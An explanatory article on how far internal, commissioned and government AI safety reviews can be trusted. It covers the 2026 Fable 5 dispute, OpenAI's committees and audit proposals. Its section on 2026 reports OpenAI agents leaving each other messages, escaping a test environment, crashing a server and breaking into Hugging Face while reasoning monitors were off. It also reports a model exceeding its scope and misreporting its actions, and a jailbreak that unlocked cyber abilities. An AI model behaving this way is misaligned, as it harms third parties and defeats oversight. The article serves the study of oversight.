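# Credibility of Internal and Government Safety Review Bodies for AI and Military AI

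## What are safety review bodies, and what makes one credible?

A safety review body is a standing or temporary group that judges how safe a system or an organisation's practices are, or examines what happened in an incident. Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run such bodies, and armed forces used them to review weapons long before AI. Most people affected by a review lack the models, records or expertise to repeat it, so they have to decide how far to believe its findings.

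A dispute in the United States in June 2026 shows the difficulty. On 12 June the government put export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics. The full statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), adds that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration Anthropic saw turned up minor, known software flaws that other public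 models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more serious account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. Amazon's spokesperson said the company does not share details of its discussions with governments.

On 30 June the administration lifted the controls. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that new classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and out of a model) blocked the technique 99.9% of the time, and that the federal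 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had stress-tested them. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, put the rate at about 99%, which could mean ten times as many failures. Almost nobody outside the companies and agencies involved had everything needed to check either the finding of danger or the later finding of safety: the technique, both versions of the safeguards and some idea of what the unguarded model can do.

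### The kinds of body

Some review bodies are part of the developer. A board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, consists of company directors, who can usually overrule the executives. A management safety group consists of executives and senior staff, who advise on a launch or approve it. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether work on a model should go ahead. Internal auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. They can confirm that a company ran every test its policy requires without assessing whether the policy requires enough. The term "internal review body" covers all of these, as well as any military body made up of the service's own staff or appointees.

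In a commissioned review, a company or government asks outsiders to assess it and sets or negotiates the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, observes that such work is usually done under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence its timing, scope and publication. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems, documents or staff.

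Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Armed forces have two older kinds of review. A military test office, such as the Pentagon's, runs or oversees operational testing, in which typical users try a weapon under realistic conditions before the service fields it in full. In a legal weapons review, lawyers decide whether a state could lawfully use a new weapon at all. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of states that have joined the protocol. The two reviews answer different questions, so a legal clearance is only weak evidence that a weapon works. Someone in authority may also set up a temporary inquiry after an accident or a dispute, which dissolves once it has reported. Its members usually work backwards from a known failure, whereas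 reviewers before a launch have to anticipate possible failures.

"Clearance" here means a review body's finding that a system or practice is acceptably safe, not permission to read secrets. Its value depends heavily on what the reviewers were looking for. According to the statement that IT-Online reprinted, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Amazon's workaround, which Anthropic considers narrow, does not contradict that result. But the tests did not rule out narrower jailbreaks that a government would object to.

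### Independence, access, authority and credibility

A review body is independent if the party it reviews does not control its appointments, pay, scope, methods, publication or dismissals. Reviewers who are paid by a charity and chosen by an outside panel still lack independence over publication if the company can edit their report. Brundage and colleagues argue that independence matters because cohesive teams censor their own doubts, and because developers racing for market position press safety staff to narrow a review or sign it off early. They propose remedies including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

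An interest in the outcome does not always make a finding worthless, though. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, as Jacobs reports, and it was Amazon's researchers who found the workaround. Bad news from someone who stands to lose by it is usually stronger evidence than good news from the same person. (Amazon also sells AI models of its own, so its interests here were mixed.)

Access covers the models, records, code, people and time available to reviewers, and who decides what they see. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues would include the internals of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Time is easy to overlook, but reviewers who get everything on this list only two days before a launch have less access than the list suggests.

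Authority is the power to compel evidence, require a reply, or delay or stop a release or deployment. The US government showed considerable authority on 12 June, when its order took effect immediately.

A safety review body is credible to the degree that its findings give an outsider good reason to change their mind. Authority helps only indirectly, because reviewers who can demand documents will probably see more of what matters. An official who halts a product without giving details gives outsiders little to go on beyond the fact that the official acted. An inquiry with no power over anybody can be very persuasive if it publishes its evidence.

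In practice, reviewers with more access tend to be less independent. A company's own staff see the most but have the strongest reasons to judge it favorably. Outsiders have fewer such reasons but often see only the public product. Other industries have partly solved this problem, and Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite finance and medicines as examples in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. In finance, external auditors get comprehensive access to a firm's internal affairs and keep the details confidential, so outsiders rely on the auditors' conclusions without seeing the ledgers. In medicines, the US regulator inspects manufacturers and publishes the results.

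Both papers recognise a weakness in the comparison with finance. Financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, but the standards for advanced AI are new and go out of date quickly. Even an auditor with complete freedom and access could therefore lack a good test of whether a system is safe. Manheim and colleagues worry about "safety washing", where audits make AI look safe without dealing with the risks, and they want a permanent board to keep revising the audit methods.

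Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any substantial deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies or would like to, so they have an interest in more audits being done. Their low grade for existing reviews is harder to attribute to that interest, since their own organisations carried out some of those reviews. If the grade is right, no current review that clears a leading AI developer can rule out that the developer misled its reviewers.

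### Being trusted and deserving trust

Public trust in a review body may not match the quality of its work. Surveys measure that trust, and three from 2025 and 2026 allow some comparison between kinds of reviewer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release. Anthropic (2026) paid for a much larger survey, with 51,993 respondents, on whom Americans trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults during the Fable 5 dispute and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

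| Survey of US respondents | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whom do you trust with decisions about AI? | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to judge whether the model is safe? | no figure | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

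The order is the same in each row. The percentages are not comparable across rows, because Gallup asked who people would prefer to do the work, and Anthropic's question covered much more than safety reviews. Anthropic is also an interested party, although a ranking that puts AI companies last is probably not the result it wanted.

The Verasight row is the most relevant, but the table omits its largest figure, the 56% who said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 38% of Republicans trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Republicans could see no more of the test results than anyone else, so a gap between them and the rest of the public must come largely from what people already thought of the government and Anthropic.

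National differences in trust suggest something similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore and 54% on average worldwide. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in how well governments regulate AI, but a survey cannot show how much.

Support for outside review in general is very high. In the June poll, Verasight found 89% in favour of independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. TechRound reports that in Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found 89% in favour of an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% who feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. These respondents endorsed the idea of independent oversight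 without seeing a particular reviewer's contract, and any company can describe its reviewer as independent.

### What a clearance is worth as evidence

A small probability model helps to show what would make trust in a clearance reasonable. Let p be the chance, before any review, that a system is unsafe. Suppose that for every unsafe system there is some decisive piece of evidence. Let a be the chance that the reviewers see it, d the chance that they recognise what it means once they have seen it, and r the chance that they report it once they have recognised it. They sound the alarm only if all three things happen, which has probability a × d × r, or adr. Otherwise they clear an unsafe system, with probability 1 − adr. If they always clear safe systems, Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a clearance:

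P(unsafe | cleared) = p(1 − adr) / [p(1 − adr) + (1 − p)]

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, so p = 20%. If the three links a, d and r are each 0.8, then adr is 0.512, and the reviewers catch about 102 of the unsafe systems. They clear the other 98 along with all 800 safe ones. About 10.9% of the 898 cleared systems are therefore unsafe, roughly half the original 20%.

If any one of the three falls to 0.1, the reviewers catch about 13 unsafe systems and clear the other 187. The risk after clearance is then about 19%, so an outsider who started at 20% has learned almost nothing.

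| Chances of seeing, recognising and reporting | adr | Risk after clearance (from 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.9 | 0.729 | 6.3% |
| All at 0.8 | 0.512 | 10.9% |
| Two at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.100 | 18.4% |
| Two at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.064 | 19.0% |

If one link is weak, perfecting the other two barely helps. Brilliant reviewers with complete freedom to publish are of little use if they never see the decisive file. Reviewers who see everything are also of little use if they aren't allowed to report it. To bring the risk from 20% down to 1%, each link would have to hold about 98.6% of the time.

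The three chances correspond loosely to the terms defined above. Access determines a, expertise and method determine d, and independence mainly affects r, though a company that controls the scope of a review can also lower a. All three chances apply only to unsafe systems. A developer may usually give reviewers generous access but give much less when there is something to find, in which case its usual record overstates a.

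Outsiders rarely know these values, which makes a review less credible to them. Suppose the reviewers do manage 0.8 on each link, but the terms of the review are secret, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that one link has dropped to 0.1. Averaging the two cases, the outsider would put the risk after clearance at about 15.1% instead of 10.9%. Publishing the terms would make the same review more credible.

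Among other things, the model leaves out false alarms, so any refusal to clear a system would prove it unsafe. But Anthropic's complaint about the June order was that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. If reviewers wrongly refuse one safe system in five, and everything else stays as in the 0.8 example, a cleared system has a 13.2% chance of being unsafe, and only 39% of refused systems are actually unsafe.

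Multiplying the three chances is correct if d and r are conditional, as defined above. Someone who instead estimates an overall rate for each link also has to consider how often the links fail together. If each link holds in 80% of cases, the chance that all three hold ranges from 40%, when no two fail in the same case, to 80%, when all three fail in the same cases. The risk after clearance falls from 13.0% to 4.8% across that range.

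Real systems are also not simply safe or unsafe, and p changes over time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect a serious review may fix problems beforehand, which lowers p. After the review, p can rise again because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it lapses.

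## How independent are the safety bodies inside AI companies?

No safety body inside an AI company is fully independent, because the company supplies most of its information and usually chooses its members. But some bodies depend on the company much more than others. This section starts with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because two state attorneys general and a lawsuit have made some of its workings public.

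### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its board. The members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to judge decisions he was responsible for. After the committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

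Under the new arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, and it also receives reports on how models behave after release. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until company leaders have addressed its concerns. Most of its information comes from the people it oversees, who can choose what to emphasise. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives members at least one other way to learn about problems.

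The committee gained outside backing in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups, goes through the commitments one by one. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. (The lawyers regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so their judgements of OpenAI are those of a critic.)

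Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he is allowed to observe every meeting of the corporation's board and see the safety information it receives. The other three members of the safety panel sat on both boards when O'Brien wrote. Three of the four people who could halt a release therefore also helped govern the company that would lose money from the delay. They had a duty to disregard the money, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. The agreements require the nonprofit to have a second director with no seat on the corporation's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named one.

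Staffing is another weak point. The corporation must give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs, free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. Any staff who help the nonprofit oversee the corporation therefore come from the corporation itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on this oversight, and the committee's members are part-time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A year later he was one of the lawyers who signed the critical report.

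O'Brien also asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He answered in May 2026, as a witness in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback.

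This is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than approve everything it receives. But Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the agreements let the committee require them. If the company has always agreed to the requests, nobody has seen what happens when the company refuses one. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how many it reviewed.

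Even with the total, outsiders could tell little about how risky the cleared models are. Suppose, for illustration, that the committee had reviewed 20 releases and objected to two. In the probability model of the previous section, where p is the share of systems that are unsafe and adr is the chance that reviewers catch an unsafe one, the rate of objections is p × adr, leaving aside false alarms. A 10% rate could come from a careful company with a strong committee or a careless company with a weak one. In the first case, if 12.5% of the models are unsafe and the committee catches 80% of those, a cleared model has about a 2.8% chance of being unsafe. In the second, if half of the models are unsafe and the committee catches a fifth of them, the chance is about 44%. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to know why the committee objected and how the models it cleared turned out.

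### What the committee did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

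OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee had poor access to information at a critical time. Otherwise, it is now in the awkward position of overseeing an inquiry that covers its own response.

In August OpenAI slowed its work on a new model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities, and that its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work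 out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain's account describes the company pausing some training and testing, but does not mention the committee.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents exceeded their instructions. Neither report mentions the committee.

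The committee may still have played a part in any of these decisions. Company leaders are supposed to brief it on major releases, so they probably told it something about GPT-6.1 Astra. On the public record, however, the credit goes to researchers and managers. The decision suggests that somebody inside OpenAI can stop a valuable product, but it is only weak evidence that the committee can. Concern for reputation may also have played a part, because the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies were under pressure over safety.

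### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, makes many of the company's technical judgements about safety. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership appoints the members and can reject their recommendations, although the board can reverse the leadership's decision. The members therefore probably know more about any given model than the board committee does, but they have much less protection from the executives.

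OpenAI has not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it predates the agreements with the attorneys general and leaves out the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first. SB 53 lets California penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, but that policy does not give the Safety Advisory Group those duties, so OpenAI could presumably sideline the group without breaching it. The newer policy also deals mostly with models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face incident began during internal testing.

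### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides safety oversight between a trust and its executives. In September 2023, it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. They cannot block a model themselves, but they can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a number that rises over time to a majority of the board. In May 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but the 2023 announcement did not specify how large.

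Decisions about particular models have come under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses. In the October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. They reported their decision to the board and the trust, and the company published summaries of the reports behind it. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. A founder probably understands the company's models very well, but he is hardly a disinterested judge of whether to launch one, because he has good reason to care about the company's future.

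Google DeepMind's councils are even closer to management. In 2025 its chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and its co-founder Shane Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council on extreme risks (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after a corporate body, such as one of these councils, had judged the safety case adequate. That body could therefore block a release, but its members work for the company and answer to its management.

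| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it can stop | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Presumably the same board | Model releases | Little beyond its chair's testimony |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company leadership | Nothing alone; it advises | Some conclusions, in the company's reports on new models |
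| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees serve one-year terms; shareholders can change the trust | Nothing directly; it elects directors | Names of trustees and of the directors they choose |
| Anthropic's scaling-policy reviewers (2024 version) | The company | The company and its board | Training and release | Summaries of test and safeguard reports |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Company management | Company management | Release of models at dangerous capability levels | Company summaries of safety tests |

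OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are the most independent of these bodies on paper. The committee has more direct power, but the trust overlaps less with the people it oversees.

Google had earlier tried to bring in outsiders. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company had picked the members and set their task, and outsiders whom a company can dismiss at will are not well placed to defy it.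 The episode is little guide to whether the council's advice would have been any good.

### Evidence from review boards in other organisations

There is little research on how internal AI review boards work in practice. In one useful study, *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) approached 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them for 30 to 60 minutes each between July and September 2023. They set quotas to include people from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, and chose technical staff over executives.

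Eight of the 17 worked with a board that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, all of them in health or finance, where regulators have long expected formal checks. The technology board reviewed only documentation and could not block an algorithm.

The most common difficulty was a tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 interviewees described. Seven said that colleagues saw review as a cost because it slowed development. Two, from finance and health care, said that their organisations would not compromise even when review was expensive. Hardly any interviewees could say what success looked like. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance interviewee measured success by the absence of public failures, although a board could also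 avoid these by luck. Some interviewees said that staff in these roles were often among the first to lose their jobs because the harms they prevented never appeared in performance figures.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective internal arrangements, but this finding reflects what practitioners believe, as the study did not compare accident rates with and without a board. They also warn that the sample is deliberately narrow, that technical staff may not see how the whole organisation works, and that the interviews came before major American and European AI rules. Three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions, which makes a company's announcement that it has a safety board less reassuring on its own. The study included only one board from the technology sector, so it can't be used to estimate how common powerless boards are there.

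### The proposal for an internal audit function

A safety committee usually assesses whether a model is fit for release. Someone also has to check whether the committee receives accurate information and whether staff follow its decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use internal audit for this, as banks and listed companies already do.

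Under this design, a chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The audit team is separate from the product and safety teams, and its pay and targets are not tied to launches. The chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes an audit plan for the board to approve, usually covering the next 12 months. Some audits examine the models. Others examine the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring, or the decision-making, such as whether the right people signed off a launch. Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on audits of decision-making alone. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before hackers breached it in 2017, but it had failed to patch known flaws.

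The company then has to staff the function with employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may suspect them of reviewing their own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Auditors who come from the company's technical teams should have a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design.

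The mixed model can limit what outsiders see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a list of detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence.

The next choice is how much the auditors can see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four tiers of information:

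| Tier | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Structural | Safety policies, governance frameworks, organisation charts |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests |
| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code |

The Hugging Face incident shows why the lower rows matter. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used internally, but later acknowledged that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved. An auditor with access to the logs could have discovered this, whereas the policies alone could only have confirmed that OpenAI intended to monitor. Technical access carries the greatest security risk, so the proposal limits that risk through measures such as time-limited access and controlled "clean rooms"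 for examining sensitive material.

Finally, the company has to decide how often to audit. Auditors usually review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company would release about three between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for slow-moving matters such as board oversight, and more frequent ones for models, for the systems that change fastest, and for areas where something has gone wrong. A rapid review after an unexpected event would take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Automated auditing could run continuously, but its initial cost would be high.

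The paper proposes this but does not test it at an AI company. An auditor who reports to the board would probably keep it better informed, but would be independent only of the managers, not of the directors. Outsiders would therefore benefit only if they trusted the board or if the board published the results.

### Is an internal body worth having?

A strong argument for internal bodies is that they can learn of problems early. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could have used it, and no outsider could have done so without an invitation. Yet insiders misread about two months of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Better access might not have helped an outside reviewer either, unless that reviewer was also better at recognising trouble.

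Internal reviewers can also act quickly. One finance interviewee in the study by Hadley and colleagues said low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. Speed helps when the decision is to stop, but in July OpenAI resumed its evaluations three days after the agents had crashed a server, and a slower process that kept the evaluations on hold might have prevented the attack.

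Insiders have a clear advantage in access to secrets. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, or copies of the model itself, could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and every additional organisation that holds them is another place they could be stolen from. Insiders can also act on what they learn. Kolter's committee obtained two delays and, by his account, met no resistance, whereas outside evaluators often have no power beyond what the company has agreed to and what they are free to publish.

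Shared interests weaken all of this evidence, though not equally. A body made up of insiders will probably object readily when a delay costs the company little, so the real test is whether it objects when a delay would be expensive. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks expensive, which makes it better evidence than a short postponement. The two delays that Kolter described could have been expensive or cheap.

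Confidentiality is the easier problem to reduce. The need to protect some secrets hardly explains why the public learned only through a lawsuit that a committee had asked for two delays, since Kolter's testimony gave that number without revealing how any model works. OpenAI must soon publish its first annual report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain wants the report to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or halted a release, what staff and funding the committee has, and when the company told it about the incidents that led up to the attack on Hugging Face.

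## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewers?

It probably matters a great deal. The best evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors made about 80% fewer false reports of compliance when factories no longer hired or paid them and other people checked their work. AI companies still choose their outside reviewers. Experts see this as a concern at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

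### How bias arises without fraud

A reviewer can favour a client without writing anything they believe to be false. Safety reviews involve many judgement calls, such as whether a strange result deserves another week of testing, and a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to settle them in the client's favour. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about assessors that come to rely on regular work from one AI company. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

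The problem is worse when an audit firm also sells consulting to the company it audits, because a critical audit can then cost the firm far more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Individual reviewers can have similar conflicts of interest. Some have worked at AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, so they lose money if their findings hurt the company. Others may hope for a job at the company they are reviewing.

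Clients can also get lenient results by choosing lenient reviewers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor.

This kind of shopping can mislead outsiders even if every reviewer is honest. In the earlier example, 20% of systems were unsafe, and a reviewer had a 51.2% chance of catching an unsafe one. Suppose a company can quietly try three such reviewers and publish only the verdict it likes best. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, all three catch an unsafe system only about 13% of the time, so the company can publish a clearance in the other 87% of cases. The chance that a cleared system is unsafe is about 17.8%, compared with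 10.9% after a single review. If the company had to publish all three verdicts, and one alarm was enough to withhold clearance, that chance would be about 2.8%.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits in 1996 for plants that could cause serious pollution. Each plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

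Plants still bought cheap, favourable reports despite these rules. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors paid the lower price were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

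- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

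Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. If plants had been controlling their pollution just well enough to pass, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up data.

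The new system removed most of the false reporting. The table covers all the pollutants, and the figures for the new system combine several of the paper's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

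Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, about 34% of passes were false under the old system and about 8% under the new one. In terms of the probability model, the reform made auditors more likely to report the problems they found. It probably also made them more likely to find problems, because some had not been taking the samples.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Because the same firm reported more honestly when its incentives changed, a reviewer's good record with one client is only limited evidence about its work for another on different terms.

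Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

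The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. The cuts that followed honest audits came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where plants exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where they exceeded it more than tenfold.

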